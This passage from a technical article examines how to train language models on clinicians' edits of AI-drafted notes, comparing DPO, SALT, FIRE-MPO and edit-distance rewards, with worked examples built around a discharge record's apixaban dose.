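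$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \sum_k \log \pi(y_{w,k} \mid x, y_{w,<k}) - \sum_k \log \pi(y_{l,k} \mid x, y_{l,<k})$$

Suppose the physician changes the dose in a 400-token record from 5 to 2.5, and the dose is the 150th token, counting each number as one token. The first 149 tokens are identical in both versions, so they cancel. At the dose, training makes 2.5 more likely and 5 less likely, as intended. The last 250 tokens are also identical, but they follow different doses. Training therefore makes "mg twice daily", the follow-up plan and everything else after the dose more likely when they follow 2.5 and less likely when they follow 5. Both of these effects change the same network, and neither reflects anything the physician corrected.

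This problem arises when developers train the language model directly on the edits, which saves them a stage of training. A separate reward model avoids it because it scores whole records and assigns no probabilities to their words. Its score only has to reflect the two changed characters.

### How the better answer can become less likely

The DPO loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose, with unrealistically large numbers, that the probability of the edited record falls from 20% to 10% and that of the draft from 10% to 1%. The ratio rises from 2 to 10, so the loss falls. But the records' combined probability drops from 30% to 11%, and the other 19 percentage points go to records that no physician has seen.

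*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement: the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as training reduces the loss. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as the same dose in different words, but the paper calls it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

They showed that this can happen even with one prompt and one-word answers. They used DPO to train small language models to prefer one reply over another when asked whether they agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", its probability for "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model that learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" shifted probability to "No" and "Never".

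A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, and each token in its vocabulary as another. It scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of the two lists. Training on a pair moves the text's list in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list. In a real model the tokens' lists change too, but this example keeps them fixed. Suppose that "No" is preferred to "Never", and that "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0), where the first number stands for disagreement and the second for emphasis. The direction is then (−0.2, −1). Adding this to the text's list changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, that of "No" by −0.2 and that of "Yes" by +0.2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both, because nothing in the loss preserved the disagreement that "No" and "Never" shared.

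In the same way, a correction from 5 mg to 2.5 mg contains no information about 10 mg. Nobody seems to have tested whether training on dose corrections makes a third dose more likely, but DPO's loss would not prevent it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that displacement can do harm there because only a few answers are correct. A dose field also has few correct answers, so displacement could do similar harm.

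All this suggests that edits are especially risky training data, since the two versions are so alike. Pal and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested the idea by sorting pairs from public preference datasets by similarity and training models on groups of 512 pairs. Edit distance did not predict displacement. In almost all of the groups sorted this way, the preferred answers became more likely. A measure based on the model's internal representations did much better. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of these representations over the preferred and the rejected answer, it is

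$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The probability of preferred answers fell more in groups that scored higher on this measure. This result only partly rules out edit distance as a cause, because these datasets pair separately written answers, and even their most similar pairs are unlikely to resemble two records that differ in one dose.

Displacement can also reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly learning to prefer one refusal to another. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores worked better, raising the refusal rate.

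Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should select pairs with clearly different answers. A hospital that followed this advice might discard its most precise corrections and lose the minimal contrast that makes edits attractive. The CLAIR experiment suggests that developers could instead keep these pairs and use a loss that explicitly makes the preferred answer more likely.

### Repairs to the whole-answer loss

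DPO comes from an objective with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so one might expect the penalty to stop displacement. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain why it doesn't. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a second objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the training data. Let $t$ be an answer's new probability divided by its original one. Each answer's contribution to the penalty is proportional to

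$$f(t) = t \log t$$

This function is zero at $t = 1$, where nothing has changed, but reaches its minimum of −0.37 at $t = 1/e \approx 0.37$. The penalty is therefore lowest when the training answers have become less likely. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs, which is nearly always true, the best solution to the second objective cuts every training answer, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of its original probability.

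Pipano and colleagues replace the function with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at $t = 1$. The resulting loss looks like DPO's, except each answer has its own $\beta$, the usual value divided by $t$. If the preferred answer's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, which counteracts a further fall. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts, the new loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

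Other repairs start from what happens during training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as on the training examples. *ACPO* (2026) tracked the implicit scores of both answers under DPO in models that read images. The preferred answer's score rose briefly and then declined, falling markedly after step 1,000. ACPO's asymmetric constraint kept that score fairly steady and acted mostly on the rejected answer. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply, lowering the probability of the whole answer. Adding a regularisation term kept the preferred answers' probability about the same throughout training.

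These repairs should make DPO safer to use on edits, although the experiments did not use expert corrections. They still give each record a single score, which does not separate the wrong dose from the acceptable follow-up plan.

### Treating kept, deleted and inserted words differently

An edit shows which words the physician changed, so a loss can treat them differently from the rest. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, introduced an early method of this kind, called SALT (Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training). Software first aligns the draft with the edited version, using an algorithm that biologists developed in 1970 to compare proteins. Training then makes kept and inserted tokens more likely and deleted tokens less likely. With $p_t$ for the probability of a token given the source and the preceding text in its own version, a loss with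 these aims is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\,w_{\text{kept}} \sum_{\text{kept}} \log p_t \;-\; w_{\text{ins}} \sum_{\text{inserted}} \log p_t \;-\; w_{\text{del}} \sum_{\text{deleted}} \log(1 - p_t)$$

The weights $w$ set how much each group counts, and kept tokens count in both versions. (One of the paper's formulas also penalises inserted tokens, which is probably a mistake because it contradicts the paper's stated aims.) For the line with the apixaban dose, the method differs from DPO as follows.

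| Words | Status | Effect of DPO | Effect of SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| apixaban | Kept, before the edit | Cancels out | More likely |
| 5 | Deleted | Less likely | Less likely |
| 2.5 | Inserted | More likely | More likely |
| mg twice daily | Kept, after the edit | More likely after 2.5, less likely after 5 | More likely after both |

Suppose that all weights are 1 and that, after the word "apixaban", the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the deleted dose, 5, and 0.2 to the inserted dose, 2.5. The deleted dose adds $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ to the loss and the inserted dose adds $-\log 0.2 = 1.61$. A kept word with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.05. If training lowers the probability of the deleted dose to 0.10 and raises that of the inserted dose to 0.85, the two doses together add 0.27.

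Many edits are harder to divide up. In the paper's example, a user changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The alignment keeps "patient" and "aspirin" and marks everything else as changed. SALT then treats "aspirin" as a word the user verified, although the edit reversed the claim about it. It also makes "daily" less likely, even though nothing is wrong with the word itself.

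Insertions cause a worse problem. One draft in the dataset contained "chest pain" for a patient who had reported none, and the user changed it to "Denies chest pain". The user deleted no words, so SALT doesn't penalise any. By its rules, it even makes "chest pain" more likely, because both words remain in the edited version. The same problem arises when a physician adds "not" to a sentence.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that complicated edits can lead the alignment to reward or penalise the wrong tokens. They suggest recording changes as the user makes them, though this takes more engineering work. A form with named fields already does this for doses and frequencies, which is a practical reason to use field-level edits. But even a perfect record would not show whether the user corrected an error or followed a personal preference.

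### What physicians' edits added

The edits came from users of Abridge's software, which turns conversations between doctors and patients into clinical notes. Ten physicians contributed 215 conversations. They and their scribes corrected the draft notes as part of their normal work, without instructions from the researchers, and changed about 6% of the tokens on average. Yao and colleagues trained on 70 notes from seven of the physicians, which gave 1,279 short passages, each with a draft and an edited version.

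The main model was T5-small, which had already learned to write notes from a larger set of conversations. Compared with SFT on the edited versions alone, SALT raised word overlap with the physicians' versions from 57.8 to 58.4 and the match in medical concepts from 61.0 to 62.1, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap for both measures. With SALT, the model used 5% fewer of the words that users had deleted, but also 7% fewer of the words they had added. The results were better for medical concepts, with 1% fewer of the deleted ones and 7% more of the added ones.

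Training on the edits made the model worse at its original task. Word overlap on the older conversations fell from 36.1 to 34.3 with SFT and to 34.8 with SALT. Mixing in older examples, and treating their human-written notes as if they were edits of the model's drafts, brought the score back to 36.3. A hospital that keeps training on recent corrections would need a similar safeguard.

The comparison with DPO used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model even then. In the table, ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model's implicit score was higher for the edited version than for the draft. ROUGE-1 and METEOR measure how similar the model's notes are to the edited versions.

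| Training method | Ranking accuracy | ROUGE-1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on edited versions | 0.368 | 0.381 | 0.292 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.484 | 0.379 | 0.301 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.532 | 0.372 | 0.291 |
| SALT | 0.591 | 0.394 | 0.320 |

SALT did best on every measure, including the ranking of pairs, which DPO directly trains. Yao and colleagues attribute this to DPO's penalty on the whole draft, most of which the physicians had kept. That is plausible, but SALT also includes an SFT term on the edited version, which their DPO loss lacked. In Berger and colleagues' translation experiments, preference training worked best with such a term. A comparison with DPO plus SFT would have shown how much of SALT's advantage came from treating kept and changed tokens differently.

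### Small corrections and large rewrites

*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao et al., 2024) compared the two methods again, on summaries of hospital notes. Privacy rules make clinicians' edits hard to obtain, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the edits instead. In one version of the data they inserted errors into good reference summaries, and in the other they tried to improve a small model's summaries. The models trained were GPT-2, this time with 1.5 billion parameters, and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two medical students then compared 50 summaries from each trained model with summaries from a model trained only with SFT, and chose the more accurate one in each pair.

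In the data with inserted errors, the two versions in a pair had a word overlap of 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.55 for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4 made much smaller edits.

| Editor and trained model | DPO's win rate against SFT | SALT's win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Llama 2 | 60% | 74% |
| GPT-4, GPT-2 | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, Llama 2 | 60% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-2 | 62% | 44% |

On automatic measures of accuracy, SALT beat DPO for both models when GPT-4 made the edits. The students' choices were less consistent, and a 14-point gap across 50 summaries is only seven cases. SALT lost its advantage when GPT-3.5 made the edits, often rewriting whole sentences. Mishra and colleagues think these rewrites made the alignment match the wrong words, which added noise. This explanation fits the way SALT works, and the method is better suited to a physician who corrects a dose than to one who rewrites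 the assessment.

The attempts to improve summaries produced poor training data. A doctor and two medical students reviewed ten examples and preferred the edited summary only 27% of the time when GPT-4 had edited it, and 33% when GPT-3.5 had. Llama 2 did clearly worse after training on these pairs than after plain SFT. The models of the time were far more reliable at inserting errors than at improving summaries, and the reviewers preferred the corrupted summary in only 7% of cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what real physicians' corrections would have achieved.

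### Rewarding only the decisive words

A newer method leaves kept text out of the reward altogether. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about medical images and write X-ray reports. Two reports may differ only in whether they place a shadow in the left or right lung, and which one is correct depends on that word.

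The FIRE-MPO paper first examined which words receive DPO's reward. It compared three trained models on the same chest X-ray reports, measuring how much each had raised the probability of the medical words relative to the reference model. DPO's model raised it most on 14% of the correct reports, MMedPO's on 27% and FIRE-MPO's on 59%. MMedPO gives more weight to clinically important pairs. If the three methods were equally good at this, each would have come first on about a third of the reports. On the non-medical words, DPO came first most often, at 36%.

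To create its training pairs, FIRE-MPO starts from the model's own answer. If the answer contains a clinical error, another AI model replaces only the wrong statement, and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer. If the answer is right, the other model inserts a plausible error to create the rejected one. Let $D_w$ and $D_l$ be the tokens on which the two versions differ, and let $s_i$ be the implicit score of a single token. The main part of the loss is

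$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{i \in D_w} s_i - \sum_{j \in D_l} s_j\Big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

The second term compares the model's probabilities for each next token with those of the reference model and penalises differences in both directions. Kept words therefore stay roughly as likely as they were, whereas SALT makes them more likely. FIRE-MPO also shows the model a copy of the image with noise over the relevant spot and reverses the preference on that copy, so that the model does not learn to give the right answer without evidence.

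The table compares FIRE-MPO with DPO and two earlier methods, RRPO and Mask-DPO, that also restrict the reward to part of the text. RRPO penalises the model for moving away from the reference model, and Mask-DPO works on whole sentences. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B is a medical model, and Qwen3-VL-4B is a general one. The score for X-ray reports emphasises medical correctness, and the average includes two sets of questions about medical images.

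| Training method | HuatuoGPT, reports | HuatuoGPT, average | Qwen3, reports | Qwen3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 61.2 | 72.2 | 63.2 |
| DPO | 71.7 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| Mask-DPO | 58.4 | 61.5 | 75.1 | 66.1 |
| RRPO | 78.8 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.3 |
| FIRE-MPO | 80.7 | 69.7 | 76.2 | 67.4 |

DPO hardly changed the quality of the reports, while FIRE-MPO raised it by 9 points for HuatuoGPT and 4 for Qwen3. Most of this gain seems to come from the text. Without the altered images, HuatuoGPT scored 81.8 on reports, slightly more than with them, and its average over the three tests was only 0.4 points lower. The method could therefore be useful for written records too.

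Without the penalty on other changes, HuatuoGPT's score on reports fell to 58.4, far below its score before any training. A reward on a few words evidently gives the model too little guidance about the rest of the report. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues argue for penalising differences in both directions, but on reports, penalising either direction alone worked nearly as well (78.8 and 81.0).

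They also trained HuatuoGPT with different combinations of data and loss and tested it on the SLAKE questions. When both answers in a pair followed the short format of the reference answers, accuracy was 62.0% with DPO's loss and 63.8% with FIRE-MPO's. With minimal edits that kept the model's own style, the figures were 64.3% and 68.1%. Minimal edits improved accuracy with either loss, and FIRE-MPO's loss added more when the pairs kept the model's style.

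AI models made all the edits in this study, and an AI model also judged the answers to the image questions. The editing models had instructions to leave the style alone, so their edits mixed fewer style changes with the corrections than many of a physician's edits would. If a physician fixed a dose and shortened a sentence in the same edit, FIRE-MPO would reward both changes.

### Three signals in one edit

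Misra and colleagues point out that one edit supplies a target text for SFT, a preference pair for DPO and a cost, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft. They ask when each is best to train on. A developer could train a model to predict the cost and then use reinforcement learning to produce drafts that need fewer edits.

Their analysis relies on an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best model, which balances a low expected cost $c(x,y)$ against staying close to the reference model. The balance assumption is

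$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Misra and colleagues assume that if the best model would write record B four times as often as record A, users are four times as likely to turn A into B as to turn B into A. They also assume that users have a chance of at least $\gamma$ of turning any draft into the best answer.

The balance assumption matters because it connects edits to the Bradley-Terry model. A pair of records can enter the data in two ways. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. The probability that $y'$ is the preferred version is the share of the first case:

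$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')}$$

(The prompt $x$ is left out for brevity.) By the balance assumption, one can replace $q(y' \mid y)$ with $\pi^*(y')$ and $q(y \mid y')$ with $\pi^*(y)$. The best model has the form $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-c(y)/\beta}$, so the reference probabilities cancel and

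$$P(y' \succ y) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the negative cost as the score, which justifies using DPO on edits even though one answer in each pair comes from a user, not the model. (The paper's last line omits $\beta$.)

The assumption is hard to believe for the apixaban record. If the physician would change only the dose, that is one token in 400 of the draft, or 0.0025, and none of the corrected record. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a 51% chance that the record with the lower dose is preferred. A much smaller $\beta$ would fix this case, but it would also turn every reworded sentence into a near-certain preference.

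Misra and colleagues prove one theorem for each signal. All three assume that the best model is among those that training can produce.

| Signal and method | Further requirements | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| Target text, SFT | The balance assumption and a chance $\gamma$ of reaching the best answer | An error that more data cannot remove |
| Preference pair, DPO | The same, and pairs that cover the differences between possible models | The number of pairs, which grows as coverage gets worse |
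| Cost, reinforcement learning | No balance assumption | How well the drafts cover the best answers, and how complex the cost function is |

SFT's remaining error is at most proportional to $1 - \gamma$ and to the distance between the drafting model and the best model. If every edit has a 90% chance of reaching the best answer, little error remains. If the chance is 10%, SFT may copy half-corrected drafts however many it trains on. DPO's guarantee has no such error term. The cost-based guarantee is attractive in theory for the apixaban case because it doesn't need the balance assumption, but it only guarantees fewer edits, not safer doses.

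The simulated users in the experiments had hidden style preferences and edited drafts either thoroughly ("strong" users, in the paper's terms) or only in part ("weak" users). Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and Qwen 3 32B played the user. The training data for each kind of user was 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. The table shows the average edit cost over 200 new drafts, all edited by strong users. Lower is better, and a cost above 1 means the number of edits exceeded the length of the draft.

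| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did well on summaries when the training edits were thorough and achieved almost nothing when they were partial. More surprisingly, DPO on thorough edits made the model worse at summaries than no training at all. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before measuring the cost. Displacement could explain the repetition, because the lost probability has to move to other outputs, but the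 researchers did not measure displacement.

Combining the two losses reduced the cost of summaries by more than 60% with either kind of user. The SFT term makes the whole edited version more likely, including the text the user kept, while the DPO term teaches the model what changed. Combining them is also the simplest method discussed here, because it doesn't require aligning the two texts. For emails with partial edits, however, the combination did no better than the untrained model and far worse than DPO alone. Misra and colleagues suspect they had not found the right balance between the two terms.

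They handle this uncertainty by training all three models and choosing among them during use. The software tries each model on incoming requests, records how much users edit its drafts, and increasingly picks the one whose drafts users edit least. At worst, this approach was 0.16 behind the best method, about the same as the combined loss. The general pattern held when a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the test user. In a hospital, however, some physicians would receive drafts from the weaker models while the software was still comparing them.

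None of the simulated users corrected a factual error, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work. They also did not run the cost-based method, whose analysis relies on a deliberately pessimistic cost estimate that is impractical to compute. The experiments therefore do not show how much a model could learn from the size of the edits alone.

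## Whether the size of an edit measures the size of the error

Misra and colleagues analyse a cost signal based on edit distance, which software can compute for every corrected draft without taking any of a physician's time. Edit distance cannot replace ratings, however, because a larger distance does not reliably mean a worse draft. Physicians also change text that was not wrong, and some of the most dangerous errors are very short.

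### A wrong dose and a reformatted paragraph

Suppose another draft of the discharge record has the right apixaban dose but a wordy follow-up plan:

> The patient should see a cardiologist in two weeks and have a blood test for kidney function in one month. If the patient notices any unusual bleeding, they should call the clinic.

The physician turns it into a list:

> - cardiologist in two weeks
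> - kidney function in one month
> - any unusual bleeding: call the clinic

The list keeps 15 of the paragraph's 36 words, in the same order. Bullets replace three of the other 21 and the remaining 18 are deleted, so the edit distance is 21 when counted in words and 116 when counted in characters.

A serious error can be very short. In *AI and the Clinical Note* (2026), a talk on monitoring AI at the University of California, San Francisco, Yazdany describes a real case in which a patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient decided to stop it, but the AI scribe, software that drafts a note from the conversation, wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

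| Edit | Words | Characters | If nobody makes the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban 5 mg to 2.5 mg | 1 | 2 | Higher risk of serious bleeding |
| "Continue tacrolimus" to "Stop tacrolimus" | 1 | 7 | The side effects go on |
| Follow-up paragraph to list | 21 | 116 | The plan takes longer to read |

Researchers usually divide the distance by length, as Misra and colleagues do. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* divides the distance $d$ between a draft $y$ and its edited version $y'$ by the length of the longer one:

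$$\text{percentage edited} = \frac{d(y, y')}{\max(|y|, |y'|)}$$

In a 400-word record, the dose correction changes one word (0.25%) and the new list changes 21 (5.25%). A reward model fitted to these percentages would treat the dose error as the less serious of the two, and best-of-N sampling would then select the record with the dangerous dose to show the physician.

Edit distance measures how much work a draft leaves for the person who corrects it. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a study in primary care, used it to estimate how many words clinicians had to correct per minute of consultation. The study sorted errors separately, into five categories that include omissions, wrong numbers and matters of style. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers evaluate software that generates clinical notes, lists edit distance among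 the most suitable measures for comparing generated notes with handwritten ones. It also reports that studies often didn't justify their choice of measures.

### What clinicians change in AI-written notes

If longer edits usually fixed worse errors, edit distance could still be a useful signal when averaged over thousands of notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports data on both the size of edits and the severity of errors from a trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. Physicians rated errors in 356 draft notes from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected). The scribe's vendor separately reported the percentage of words changed in 960 notes.

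The median note had 9.0% of its words changed. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4%, yet all 26 drafts they rated received the top quality score. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3%, and some of their drafts scored less than half the maximum. The comparison is rough because only three ear, nose and throat specialists took part, and the researchers did not match the percentage of words changed to the quality score note by note. The researchers are now looking into how well the vendor's figures correlate with physicians' ratings.

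Physicians' personal habits also affect edit distance. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician at Davis to 69.3% for another. A reward model trained to predict these percentages has to fit differences between physicians that are hundreds of times larger than the 0.25% change for a wrong dose.

Much of this editing is reorganisation. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mostly deleted, merged and reframed text, and that how much they edited depended most on the section of the note. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians supervised an AI system that interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes. Many of their edits shortened the notes. An independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality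 of care after the edits, although in 40% of cases the physicians believed they had a clinically significant reason to edit.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) report findings more favourable to edit distance. They classified 713 edits from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of these edits, 40.0% involved tests and other orders, 27.3% involved medication, and only 7.2% involved tone or degree of certainty. But their scheme had no code for shortening or reorganising, so deleting the remark "EEG not done" (a test of brain activity) counted as an edit to a test.

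Their examples also show that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. One clinician replaced two words to correct "Keppra one pump BID", an impossible dose of an epilepsy drug measured in milligrams, to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Another added eight words to say it had been a pleasure to see the patient. A description of the clinician's intention may be more useful than the edit distance. Jeong and colleagues had a language model write such descriptions, which isolated the change in meaning better than the two raw versions of the note did.

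Another weakness of edit distance as a reward is that an unedited draft gets the best possible score whether or not anyone read it. At Davis, 14.9% of the 960 notes had no edits. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring both unedited and heavily edited notes to check whether physicians are still reviewing drafts carefully. In a talk, Yazdany also asks whether editing behaviour is changing over time, citing a 2026 conference poster by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues. If physicians at a hospital edit less each month, the drafts may be getting better, or the physicians may be checking them less.

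### A reward model from professional writers' edits

Edits can still support a graded reward if the grades come from something other than edit distance. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models for writing quality on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that professional writers had edited. The writers removed clichés, ornate phrases and unnecessary explanation. The corpus also includes quality scores from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing.

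This gave the researchers two kinds of training data, one for training models to pick the edited version from a pair and one for training them to predict the score of a single version. They tested the models on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Training data | Average accuracy | Without the smallest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs only | 67.7% | 71.1% |
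| Scores only | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 72.7% |

Average accuracy was higher with data on how much better the edited version was, but most of the gain came from one dataset of only 144 pairs, which counts as much in the average as datasets of more than 1,000. Without that dataset (last column), the advantage of using both kinds of data shrinks from 6.6 points to 1.6. Some of the accuracy may also reflect an ability to recognise AI-written text, since commercial software for detecting such text reached 65.0% with no training on writing quality.

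The researchers then tested the combined model on new text. Language models wrote 100 drafts and 20 edited versions of each. Nine professional writers, recruited through leading creative writing programmes, ranked three texts at a time: the draft, a random edited version, and the version that the reward model scored highest. Three writers ranked each set, giving 300 rankings. The highest-scoring version had the best average rank, at 1.58, against 2.09 for the random version and 2.26 for the draft.

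Overall, the model agreed with the writers on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text 55% of the time when the gap between scores was half a point or less, and 80% of the time when it was above three points. The size of the gap is therefore evidence of how strongly a writer is likely to prefer one text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also took test paragraphs with about eight edits each and applied the edits one at a time. Each edit raised the reward model's median score by 0.2, or about 1.6 points over eight edits, although in training the model had seen only paragraphs with all of their edits or none.

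Adding up small gains makes sense for prose, where removing eight clichés improves a paragraph more than removing one. In a discharge record, one edit can matter more than all the others together. If each edit to a record also added 0.2 points, fixing seven wordy sentences would add 1.4 points and fixing one wrong dose would add only 0.2. A median cannot show whether important edits raise the model's score more, and none of the errors the writers corrected could have injured a reader. The study supports edit-trained rewards for style, where many small faults have similar weight.

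### Small corrections and rewrites in grammar

Researchers have long evaluated grammar correction by counting edits. A standard measure, ERRANT, compares a system's edits with those in a reference correction, so it penalises a good rewrite whose edits differ from the reference. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 14 sets of corrections, people ranked two sets of fluent rewrites first and second, while ERRANT ranked them 14th and 12th.

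Their alternative is a reward model that scores the corrected sentence against the original, without a reference correction. To train it, they collected 2,400 pairs of corrections for 1,320 sentences. Three language models judged which correction in each pair was better overall, and which was better in grammar, faithfulness to the original meaning and fluency. The models also marked whether each correction had fixed each known error. The researchers told the models to ignore the amount of editing, and kept only the pairs where all three agreed on which correction was better overall.

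When the judges compared a rewrite with a minimal edit, they preferred the rewrite 601 times and the minimal edit 560 times (52% to 48%), so the size of the change barely predicted their preference. Human raters seemed to favor rewrites more strongly. Four annotators, whose qualifications the paper does not report, preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of the cases where they reached a consensus. The paper's figures imply only about 12 such cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 95%.

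The correction that won overall also won on grammar in 2,367 of the 2,400 pairs and on fluency in 2,179, but on faithfulness in only 1,264, or 53%. The faithfulness figure is low partly because the judges had to name a winner on every criterion, even when both corrections preserved the meaning equally well. Still, the overall choices alone would give a reward model little training signal for faithfulness. That is a problem for high-stakes work because a wrong dose is an error of faithfulness.

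The trained model agreed with people on 73.3% of comparisons between a rewriting system and a conventional one, while ERRANT agreed on 39.8%. In a separate test with retrained models, including rewrites in the training data raised accuracy on such comparisons from 77.2% to 79.2% but lowered accuracy on comparisons between two conventional systems from 61.0% to 58.8%. A reward model that learns to accept large changes may therefore become slightly worse at judging small ones.

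### Weighting errors by severity

Instead of measuring the edit, developers can ask how much harm the error would have done. Taylor and colleagues turned their physicians' ratings into a quality score. A note has four possible types of error: information included by mistake, omissions, inventions and bias. With $s_k$ for the severity of type $k$, the score is

$$q = \sum_{k=1}^{4} (1 - 0.2\, s_k)$$

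A flawless note gets 4.0. A wrong medication dose, which the paper lists as an example of severity 4, lowers the score to 3.2. This penalty is much larger than 0.25%, but a note with one trivial error of each type, all rated 1, also gets 3.2. Like a weighted rubric, the score treats a certain number of minor errors as equal to one dangerous error.

### Ranking errors by kind

Ranking types of error in a fixed order of importance avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. A developer could compare two discharge records on dangerous errors first, then other factual errors, then omissions, and finally style, using each criterion only to break a tie on the ones before it. A record with a dangerous dose would then lose to one without dangerous errors, however badly written the second was.

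Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, applied such an order to answers about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They gave four language models 100 questions written by experts, with ten passages of legal text for each answer. Half of the time, the passages included the one that supported the correct answer. Otherwise, the model should have declined to answer.

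Another language model labelled each of the 2,400 answers. If the passages contained the support, the comparison went through four steps and stopped at the first difference:

1. Answering behaviour: did the model try to answer?
2. Faithfulness: do the passages support what it wrote?
3. Correctness: does it reach the same conclusion as the expert's answer?
4. Completeness: does it include the essential rule or exception?

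If the support was missing, only the first step applied, and declining won. Of 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner and the rest were ties.

Putting faithfulness before correctness involves legal judgement. Under this order, an answer with the wrong conclusion but full support for its claims ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported side remark. A lawyer might well disagree with that ranking, and Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that other rules could balance the two differently.

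Like other preference pairs, the results record only which answer won, so a win on completeness counts as much in training as a win on faithfulness. One remedy would be to require a larger gap in scores for more serious errors, by subtracting a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

For a score gap of 1.5, a margin of 3 raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.70, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. Franzone and colleagues did not test a margin. In their data, answering behaviour decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs and completeness only 38, so the model had far more examples of when to answer than of what to include. When they reviewed 40 of the trained model's remaining mistakes on a general benchmark, 55% were failures to prefer the more complete answer.

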